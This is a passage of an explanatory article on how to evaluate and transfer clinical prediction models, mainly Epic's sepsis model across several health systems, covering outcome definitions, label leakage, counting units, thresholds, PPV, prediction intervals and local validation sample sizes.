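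*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, treats the definitions of sepsis as different prediction targets. Its pooled AUROCs were higher for diagnosis codes, the kind of label Epic used for the first version of its model, than for Sepsis-3. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that even small differences in how researchers apply Sepsis-3 can change the results considerably.

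A hospital should therefore ask for results under the definition closest to its purpose. If it wants to improve its SEP-1 reporting, that is the SEP-1 definition. If it wants to find patients whom doctors would otherwise miss, none of the three definitions fits well. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event count only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis was never treated are counted as not having it.

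### Which encounters the figure includes

Mass General Brigham's emergency departments sent patients home in 68% of the encounters that Dutta's team studied. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.92 in this group and 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Sepsis occurred in 374 of the 135,163 encounters where the patient went home (0.3%) and in 4,328 of the 43,247 that led to admission (10.0%).

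Including patients who went home considerably raised the overall AUROC, to 0.89. These patients made up 70% of the encounters without sepsis, while patients admitted from the emergency department made up 74% of the encounters with sepsis. Just over half of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC therefore consist of an admitted patient with sepsis and a patient without sepsis who went home, and most of these pairs are easy to rank. A nurse on a ward has a harder task because all of the patients there were ill enough to admit.

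Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped scores by where the patient was at the time. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the differences to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients.

Alerts were no more reliable for patients who went home, even though the AUROC in that group was high. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.07 for them, against 0.26 for admitted patients, because so few of those who went home had sepsis. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was a score of 9 for all encounters, and 21% of encounters reached it. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, and 36% of those encounters reached even this higher score. A hospital that planned its ward staffing from the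 overall figures would expect too few alerts.

### Scores issued after a doctor has acted

An alert gives a doctor little new information once the doctor has ordered cultures or antibiotics. Doctors often order these before the patient meets the formal definition, so an evaluation that stops at time zero can still count such alerts as correct predictions. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has entered the data the model uses to predict it.

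Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect for the first version of Epic's model. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: intravenous fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then took the model's highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-off times.

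| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the definition and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row, where the model appears to perform well, includes scores issued when the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, the model does no better than guessing and flags only one septic patient in five.

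The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may reflect both the model's reliance on doctors' orders and the fact that any model has less data earlier in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. About 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 loss may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 may reflect its use of orders. This division is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

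The second version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* repeated the test at four health systems, moving time zero forward to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Among septic patients the model flagged, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the systems. However, the alerts were live. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures, the evaluation would correctly count the alert as coming before the doctor's suspicion, but the model would look better than it would in a silent test.

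Dutta's silent test avoids that problem, but its results are harder to interpret. Excluding scores issued after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. This was almost inevitable, because the study had already set time zero for Sepsis-3 at the first culture or antibiotic, which left few scores to exclude. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still concluded that performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

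In the lactate analysis, the AUROC fell to 0.75 while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be strange if the model had simply become less accurate. One explanation is that the restriction also changed the mix of patients. Doctors order lactate tests for sicker patients, so an analysis concentrated on those patients would contain more sepsis and fewer patients who are easy to distinguish from those with sepsis. The fall in AUROC therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the model depends on doctors' suspicions.

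Time zero may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres to read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Most studies would count an alert three hours before Sepsis-3 onset as an early warning, but in cases like these it would arrive four hours after the clinicians wanted to begin treatment. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

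### Counting stays or counting scores

A model that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces nearly 100 scores per patient a day. Evaluators can reduce these to one result per stay (the encounter level) or judge each score separately (the prediction level). At the prediction level, they must also choose a horizon, the period after a score within which the outcome must occur for an alert to count as correct.

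*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. It evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which ran silently and without local tuning. A score of 25 or more counted as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the hospitalizations (3.3%).

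At the encounter level, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for patients without it. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. At the prediction level, they took every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked for sepsis in the next eight hours, repeating this every hour from two hours after admission. Averaged over the hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

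Counting encounters and counting alerts can give different PPVs, as three invented patients show. The first develops sepsis 60 hours after admission, after alerts at hours 5, 20, 33 and 56. The second stays for five days, has six alerts and never develops sepsis. The third goes home after four hours without an alert. Counted by encounter, the model has one true positive, one false positive and one true negative, so its PPV is 50%. If an alert is correct only when sepsis develops within the next eight hours, the alert at hour 56 is correct and the other nine are false, so the PPV is 10%.

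The encounter-level count leaves out the first patient's three early false alerts because the evaluator knows when the sepsis began and looks only at the eight hours before it. At hour 5, nobody on the ward knows the onset time. The count also treats the second patient's six false alerts as one.

Another problem with the AUROC is that it compares highest scores from periods of different lengths. Suppose a patient's score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance of at least one accidental crossing is 5% over five hours, 8% over eight hours and 52% over three days. At Tufts, the median patient without sepsis stayed 4.7 hours. Most of these patients had less time to reach a high score than the eight hours counted for a patient with sepsis, which raised the AUROC.

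When patients without sepsis stay longer, the bias lowers the AUROC instead. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a neural network on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*). They first took the highest score from each patient's stay, stopping at onset for those who developed sepsis. They then gave each patient without sepsis an artificial onset time, copied from a septic patient, and ignored all later scores. This made the periods comparable and raised the AUROC by 0.08. The same bias may have contributed to the Michigan result of 0.47. Septic patients there met the definition after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so had more time to produce a high score.

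At Tufts, AUROC was 0.24 lower per prediction than per encounter, falling to 0.62, a far larger gap than at other hospitals. Dutta's AUROC fell from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour horizon, and at the four health systems it fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 with a 12-hour horizon. Local tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because the untuned model's encounter-level result at Tufts was similar to theirs. The method of averaging is a more likely explanation. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission, so each comparison included only patients who were still in hospital at that hour, and many of the easiest patients to rank had already gone home. They also started two hours after admission, although 72% of the sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. Because the patients compared changed along with the unit, a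 hospital shouldn't expect a loss of 0.24 from the change of unit alone.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later correct ones in patients who went on to develop sepsis. The simulation could not capture what staff might do after the first alert, such as checking on the patient more often. Muting also reduces the workload. In Berlin, at a threshold that caught 80% of cases, a four-hour silence cut the alarms for patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour, or from about 13 a day to about 3.

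These problems also affect scores for general deterioration. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, calculated that deterioration occurs on only about 2 in every 100 patient-days. They argued that the AUROC therefore does not help a hospital preparing to introduce such a score. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, suggested that reviews of these scores may reach conflicting conclusions because validation methods differ.

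### When counting by stay is the right choice

A hospital may use the model for a decision made once per stay, such as whether to put a patient on a sepsis watchlist or treatment pathway until discharge. An alert is then correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, even 30 hours afterwards. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts for each correct one when only sepsis within 12 hours counted. With the same scores and thresholds, the number fell to between 4 and 8 when sepsis at any later time in the stay counted.

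Kamran's team defended the highest score per stay on different grounds, arguing that it reproduces a system that alerts once, when a patient first crosses the threshold. Some hospitals' alerts do work roughly this way. Prediction-level results are also partly arbitrary, because an alert nine hours before onset is false with an eight-hour horizon and true with a 12-hour one. Do and colleagues prefer to judge every score, since staff monitor patients continuously, but they accept the highest score as a useful summary if the periods are comparable and the evaluation covers a clinically sensible window, such as the 12 hours before onset.

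Which positive predictive value (PPV) to report should depend on what staff will do with the alert. If a nurse has to respond to every alert, the hospital needs the PPV per alert, calculated over the time in which the nurse can act. If a team reviews each patient once, the encounter-level PPV is a better guide to its workload.

### What a performance claim has to specify

Evaluators also leave out some septic patients, often for good reasons. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the four-system study excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients accounted for 9.8% to 30.1% of septic encounters, with the highest share at Michigan. The study set the threshold there to flag 60% of the remaining septic patients. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60%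 to about 42%. At Tufts, the researchers excluded 119 hospitalizations in which the first score came at the onset of sepsis. If those were counted as missed, the sensitivity would fall from 62% to 56%.

The table compares four studies that all describe their outcome as Sepsis-3. Of these, the Berlin study measured organ failure with the full organ failure score, but the Tufts study used qSOFA, a shorter bedside version.

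| Study | Time zero | Main exclusions affecting septic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | The first culture or antibiotic | Stays of less than an hour |
| *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* | The first moment the patient met the full criteria | Onset in the first hour without a blood count |
| Tuttle and colleagues | A culture order, an antibiotic order and a two-point rise in qSOFA | First score at onset; gaps in the scores |
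| Do and colleagues | The rise in the organ failure score | Onset within four hours of admission |

A reader can't tell from "AUROC 0.86 for Sepsis-3" which of these rows applies, or whether the figure describes stays or scores. A usable claim names the outcome, time zero, horizon, unit and exclusions in one sentence. For the prediction-level result at Tufts, it could read:

Sepsis-3 onset was the point when a patient had a culture order, an antibiotic order and a two-point rise in qSOFA. Checked hourly from two hours after admission, the model's scores had an average AUROC of 0.62 for predicting onset within the next eight hours. This figure excludes stays with gaps in the scores and stays where the first score came at onset.

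## Naming the patients and hospitals a result covers

The sentence about Tufts describes what the model predicted and how the researchers counted, but not which patients they counted. A reader at a rural hospital, or in another country, can't tell whether an AUROC of 0.62 is relevant to their own patients. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should name the population and setting where someone intends to use the model before they choose their data, and then look for data that match. It argues that researchers too often test a model on whatever dataset is convenient, and the result describes a place where nobody plans to use the model.

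### Evidence from Manchester and a decision in London

Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates whether an emergency patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built it on data from one hospital in Manchester and tested it at others in the city. Those results match the intended use for a hospital in Greater Manchester. A London hospital adopting T-MACS needs a new test on London patients, even though the formula is the same. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, and Sperrin and colleagues consider that test very valuable for a hospital there but of little use to one in Britain.

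London's patients might be younger, for instance, or fewer of them might be having heart attacks. They might also reach hospital sooner after the pain starts, so troponin, the heart-muscle protein T-MACS relies on, would have had less time to rise in their blood.

Sperrin and colleagues would have some confidence in T-MACS at an untested British hospital if it had done about equally well at many others in Britain. Evidence from Manchester alone is weak because results from one place can't show how much performance varies between places.

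Van Calster and colleagues also conclude that some models need no external validation. If a hospital builds a model from its own large dataset for its own use, a test at another hospital only shows how the model performs somewhere it won't be used. A thorough internal validation is better evidence, as long as the developers repeat every modelling step when they correct for overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues also question the rule at some journals that a paper presenting a new model must include an external validation. They suspect that the rule encourages authors to report one setting where the model happened to do well.

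### Describing a validation gap

A hospital often has too little data or too few staff to test a model itself, so it must rely on a result from elsewhere. The validation gap is the difference between the patients and setting in that test and the hospital's own. Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing the gap in words or measuring it, then correcting for it where possible.

A description in words compares the two settings, their admission criteria and their case mix (the characteristics of their patients and how ill they are). Suppose the University of Michigan had to rely on a test of a sepsis model at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. The writer could note that MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay, and that its median encounter lasts about five hours. Michigan is a referral centre for complicated cases, where the median encounter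 lasts about 22 hours and sepsis is more than twice as common. This description takes an afternoon to write and suggests that the model will have a harder task at Michigan.

An analyst with patient records from both hospitals can measure how much the patients differ. The analyst pools the patients, labels each with the hospital they came from, and fits a second model, called a membership model, that predicts the label from age, diagnoses, vital signs and other characteristics. An AUROC close to 0.5 means the two groups look alike on everything in the data, and an AUROC close to 1 means they barely overlap. Neither result is conclusive, because the hospitals may differ in something irrelevant to the prediction, such as patients' postcodes, and groups that look alike in the data may differ in something that nobody recorded.

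The analyst can correct for the gap by reweighting the tested patients to resemble the target patients. Suppose a model flags 70% of septic patients in the emergency department and 40% of those on the wards. At the hospital that tested it, 80% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, so its overall sensitivity was 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. At the target hospital, only 40% of cases begin in the emergency department, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%.

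This method doesn't work for AUROC, because an overall AUROC also includes pairs of patients from different groups. The analyst has to weight individual patients instead. If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, the weight is

weight = p / (1 − p)

where p is the membership model's probability that a patient with these characteristics comes from the target hospital. If people over 80 make up 10% of the tested patients and 30% of the target patients, p is 0.75 for that group and each of them counts three times. Large weights are informative in themselves, since they identify the kinds of patient that the test mostly missed.

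Reweighting requires the characteristics of the target hospital's patients but not their outcomes, so a hospital can do it before anyone has worked out which of its patients had sepsis. It assumes that the model performs equally well on patients of the same recorded type at both hospitals. It can't make up for groups of patients who were absent from the test, because there are no results for them to weight. Hospitals seldom exchange patient records, and a hospital that has only another's published tables is limited to the description in words and the simple weighting by group.

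### The second Epic sepsis model at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives enough detail about each site to show how much these differences matter. It covers 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. The systems did not share patient data, so the researchers analysed each one separately.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
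|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic referral centre | One academic referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Period | Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | Aug 2023 to Feb 2025 | Aug to Sep 2024 | Oct 2023 to Oct 2024 |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
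| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of septic encounters | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's staff had told the researchers in a video meeting that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three internal test sites. The four systems' results centre on a slightly higher value but vary three times as much, so a hospital that saw only Epic's range would have underestimated the variation.

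The model did worse at the two referral centres. The researchers think it is probably better at detecting sepsis that starts in the community than sepsis that develops in hospital, which tends to be more complicated. This fits the larger share of cases that began in the emergency department at Emory and MetroHealth, and the lower AUROCs on the wards and in intensive care at Mass General Brigham.

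When every score counted separately, with a 12-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.75 at Michigan and 0.85 at MetroHealth, again 0.10 apart, so the way of counting doesn't explain the difference. The data also came from different seasons, with Michigan's from late autumn and winter and Emory's from two months of late summer. Because the four systems differ in so many ways at once, we can't tell which difference matters most.

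The figures also leave out patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of septic encounters at Michigan and 10% at Emory, a difference that may partly reflect how quickly each system draws blood and gets the result. A description of the setting should therefore include how long a first blood count usually takes.

Every system had also tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so the table covers four tuned versions, and the study did not show how the untuned model would have performed. The untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 per encounter at Tufts suggests that a hospital can get a similar result without tuning, but this is weak evidence because Tufts is only one health system and defined sepsis differently.

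### Copying a threshold from another hospital

To flag 60% of septic encounters, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory could set its threshold at 37. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold, septic patients whose highest score was between 14 and 36 would no longer trigger an alert. If they made up half of the septic patients flagged at 14, sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%, and about 400 of Michigan's 1,345 septic encounters would lose their alert. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold, it would flag more than 60% of its septic patients, but its staff would also have to answer many more false alerts.

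Scores differ between hospitals partly because of tuning, so a 37 from Emory's version of the model may not mean the same as a 37 from Michigan's. Patients also differ, and even an identical formula can give septic patients lower scores at one hospital than at another. At Tufts, the untuned model flagged 62% of septic patients at a score of 25.

A hospital can copy the target sensitivity instead of the score threshold. For example, it can choose to flag 60% of septic patients and find the threshold that achieves this in its own data. The workload will still differ between hospitals. At 60% sensitivity, about 190 of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan would have an alert, compared with about 50 at MetroHealth.

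A good AUROC reported without a threshold can be misleading. In *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026), Hooker, Rossom and colleagues tested another Epic score on 704,764 primary care patients at three health systems. The patients were aged 18 to 75 and had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. The score was meant to predict who would receive that diagnosis or overdose within 12 months. Its AUROC was 0.815, which the researchers called excellent, but its high-risk category included only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had either outcome, a sensitivity of 7.8%.

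The category did identify people at unusual risk, with a PPV of 6.9%, about 20 times the rate among all the patients. However, it included fewer than 0.4% of patients. A clinic with room for a handful of patients in an intensive programme might find it useful, whereas one that relied on it to find most people at risk would miss 92% of them. A lower threshold would find more of them and raise more false alarms. The predicted risks were also too low for the patients who went on to have the outcome, so a clinic could not safely choose a new threshold by reading the scores as probabilities.

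### Separating prevalence from accuracy

Michigan's positive predictive value (PPV) was 13%, half of Oregon's 26%. A PPV can be low because the outcome is rare or because the model raises many false alerts. Bayes' rule separates these two causes, using prevalence, which here is the share of encounters with sepsis.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

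At Michigan, true alerts were 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.025 of all encounters and false alerts were 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.163, which gives the observed PPV of 13%. With MetroHealth's specificity of 0.96, Michigan's false alerts would fall to 0.04 × 0.959 = 0.038 and its PPV would be 39%. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have made Michigan's PPV higher, so a low rate of sepsis can't explain why it was lower.

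Repeating the calculation for all four systems with Michigan's prevalence changes their order. The last column is the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds that a patient has sepsis.

| | Observed PPV | PPV if 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis | Factor by which an alert multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 13% | 3.5 |
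| Oregon | 26% | 18% | 5 |
| Emory | 25% | 30% | 10 |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 39% | 15 |

Oregon had the highest observed PPV mainly because sepsis was most common there. At equal prevalence, the systems' PPVs rank in the same order as their AUROCs. The 39% is approximate because the study rounded specificity to two decimal places, so the value could be anywhere between 36% and 42%. The lower end is more likely, because the formula gives 22% at MetroHealth's own prevalence, slightly above the observed 20%.

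Vendors and hospitals sometimes adjust a published PPV for the local rate of the outcome and treat the result as a forecast. An analyst at Michigan who did this with MetroHealth's figures would have expected about 39% of alerts to be correct, three times the share that Michigan observed. Such a forecast can mislead because specificity depends on the patients as well as the model, so the calculation doesn't show that Michigan could have reached 39%. MetroHealth's specificity was probably high because so many of its patients came in briefly with problems that looked nothing like sepsis.

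### Forecasting the result at a fifth health system

Another hospital considering the model might want to know what AUROC to expect. The average of the four results is a reasonable best guess, but the hospital also needs a range. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives a simple formula for a 95% prediction interval:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the average across sites, τ² is the variance of the true results between sites, and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer sites.

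The formula assumes that results follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for AUROCs because they can't exceed 1. In *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) simulated sets of 1,000 studies with 500,000 patients each and found that AUROCs were often skewed. A logit transformation, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), brought them much closer to normal. Without it, the upper limit for the four health systems would be 1.04.

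On the logit scale, the four AUROCs are 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44. Their mean is 1.97, or an AUROC of 0.88. Their variance is 0.179, and dividing it by four gives a squared standard error of 0.045. The square root of the variance plus the squared standard error is 0.47. With three degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, so the interval extends 1.50 on either side of the mean, from 0.47 to 3.48. This converts back to an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.97.

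This calculation weights the four systems equally and treats all the variation between them as real. Treating the variation as real does little harm, since each AUROC's margin of error is only about 0.01. A more serious assumption is that the new hospital resembles the four, all large American systems that had tuned the model.

The choice of multiplier matters even more. Snell and colleagues use two degrees of freedom for four sites, as does *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*. This raises t to 4.30 and widens the interval to 0.48–0.98. One setting in Cochrane's software replaces t with 1.96, which narrows the interval to 0.74–0.95. The worst case for a new hospital is therefore either a fairly good model or one no better than guessing, depending on which accepted convention the analyst follows. Cochrane encourages prediction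 intervals when there are about five or more studies, and warns that with fewer they can be spuriously wide or narrow.

*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) tested a COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts, and the model's interval was 0.63 to 0.87. Its lower limit is almost the same as the sepsis model's 0.62, but for a different reason. With 24 cohorts the multiplier is only about 2.07, so the width mostly reflects real differences between the cohorts, whose mean age ranged from 45 to 71. The sepsis model's interval is wide largely because it was tested at so few sites. If it had been tested in 24 health systems that varied as much as its four did, its interval would have been about 0.75 to 0.95.

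The sepsis model's per-encounter AUROCs at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, 0.86 and 0.89, are close to the middle of the interval, although those studies defined sepsis and its onset somewhat differently. So 0.62 isn't a prediction that the model will fail, but four sites are too few to rule out a poor result at the next one.

### Scanners, laboratories and other equipment

A description that covers only age, sex and illness can miss what a model depends on. The clearest example is the hip fracture network whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained it on 17,587 X-rays. They also trained networks to predict other facts from the same images, with AUROCs of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as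 a priority. Facts like these about the hospital process predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

The researchers then built test sets in which the patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| Test set | AUROC for hip fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
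| Also matched for scanner, order priority and other hospital processes | 0.52 |

Matching for age and sex made almost no difference. Hospital staff who had compared only their patients' demographics with the study's would have found a small validation gap and felt reassured. If the study's hospital sent most patients with a suspected fracture to one scanner, the network could score well by recognizing that scanner. It would lose this advantage at a hospital that assigned scanners differently.

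All of these tests used patients from the original data, so 0.52 is not a measurement from a new hospital. The last test set was small, with 411 images from 186 patients. Not every network has this weakness. When the researchers repeated the experiment on another group's hip-fracture model, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match. Still, the result for their own network is reason enough to list the scanner models in a validation and to say how the hospital assigned patients to scanners.

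Laboratory equipment can cause a similar problem. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) simulates what happens when a new site measures a predictor differently from the development site. One of its examples is a hospital that switches to another manufacturer's blood glucose monitors, which read consistently higher or lower than the old ones. In a logistic regression model, a constant shift in one measurement multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. If the factor is 2, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 18%. The calibration gets worse while the AUROC stays the same. Less precise measurements also make the model worse at ranking patients by risk. In some simulations, the loss was large enough that the model might no longer be clinically useful.

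The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses decision trees, which compare each measurement with fixed cut-offs. A shift in the readings could push some patients over a cut-off but not others, so it could also change how the model ranks patients. Measurements may also change because a hospital has adopted a model. Luijken and colleagues give the example of body weight. Once doctors know that it is a predictor, they may weigh the patients they are worried about and accept the weights that other patients report.

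### Who was in the development data

The four health systems in the sepsis study had very different patients. Black patients accounted for 66% of encounters at Emory and 5% in Oregon. The researchers checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that it varied mainly with how common sepsis was in each group. A difference in patient mix is therefore a reason to check a model's performance in each group, but it doesn't establish that the model will do badly in any of them.

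A model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, did have such a problem. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it to predict the condition up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), 94% of them men. In 2022 Jie Cao and colleagues at Michigan published a test of how well such a model would work for women. They reconstructed parts of DeepMind's model using 278,813 hospitalizations at the VA and 165,359 at Michigan, where half of the patients were women. Their version was simpler than DeepMind's best model, so their results don't apply directly to the original.

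The reconstructed model predicted severe kidney injury less well among women than among men. Its AUROC for severe injury was 0.71 among women and 0.84 among men at the VA, and 0.76 among women and 0.83 among men at Michigan. Its overall AUROC for any kidney injury in the next 48 hours looked good at both, at 0.82 for the VA and 0.85 for Michigan. The gap between women and men didn't show in that overall figure, partly because most kidney injuries are mild.

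To test whether the model had learned from too few women, Cao's team added ten decision trees fitted to Michigan's patients to the original 160. At Michigan, the AUROC for severe injury rose to 0.86 among women and 0.89 among men. At the VA, the gap between the sexes grew slightly, with an AUROC of 0.69 among women and 0.83 among men. The VA figures for women are imprecise, because only 94 women in the VA data developed a severe injury. University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that the model still performed differently for women at the two systems after the team matched them on their characteristics. Cao concluded that patient characteristics were not the only cause. The article suggests that the VA may care for women differently from men, which neither the share of women in the data nor a list of their characteristics would show. A performance claim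 for the updated model would have to give women's results separately for each health system, because the model worked well for women at Michigan and poorly for those at the VA.

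## Checking a model at a new hospital and deciding when the result expires

Even carefully described results from other hospitals only let a new hospital predict how well a model will perform there. The hospital can measure that performance by testing the model on its own patients, which is called local validation. It can run the test in stages and stop at any stage where the model does badly.

### Running the model without showing the scores

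Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, suggest starting with historical records and then running the model in silent mode, in which the software stores its scores but clinicians don't see them. Historical records supply many outcomes at once, but they may include results that reached the chart hours after their time stamps, so the model can be tested with information it wouldn't have had on the day. A silent run avoids this problem because it uses the live data feed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent run as an intermediate step that also tests data integrity and workflow before any prediction can affect a patient. A silent run can't show how nurses and doctors will respond to the alerts.

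Staff then work out which patients had the outcome. They should set the definition, time zero, horizon and unit of counting before they see any results, because an analyst who tries several definitions can pick the one that makes the model look best. Whoever labels the outcomes should not see the model's scores. If a computer rule labels them, clinicians can check it by reading a sample of charts, including some from patients whom neither the rule nor the model flagged.

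### Measuring ranking and predicted risk

The hospital next measures discrimination, or how well the scores rank patients, usually as an AUROC. It also measures calibration, for which the ratio of observed to expected cases is not enough. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* gives the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients. The AUROC was 0.81 and the ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but the calibration slope was only 0.72. The slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. A plot of observed against predicted risk showed that the predictions were accurate up to about 15% and too high above 20%. A hospital that reserved a treatment for patients with a predicted risk above 30% would therefore have treated too many people. It could not have detected this from the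 ratio, which averages over all patients.

Some models produce a score that is not a probability. The hospital can't calculate an expected number of cases from such a score, but it can record the share of patients at each score level who had the outcome.

### How many patients the test needs

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases can produce a test that is too small or needlessly large. They recommend deciding how precise the answer must be and calculating the sample size from that. For the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E), Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use this standard error:

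SE of ln(O/E) = √((1 − φ) / O)

Here O is the number of patients with the outcome and φ is their share of all patients. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 6,700 encounters to collect 200 cases. The standard error is then √(0.97 / 200) = 0.070, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.137. For a model whose predictions match the observed total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.87 to 1.15, or roughly 14% either way.

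The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. It also gives the intervals for an AUROC of 0.80, using the formula in the 2021 paper, and for a sensitivity of 60%.

| Sepsis cases | Encounters at 3% | Interval for O/E of 1 | Interval for AUROC of 0.80 | Interval for sensitivity of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,700 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 46% to 74% |
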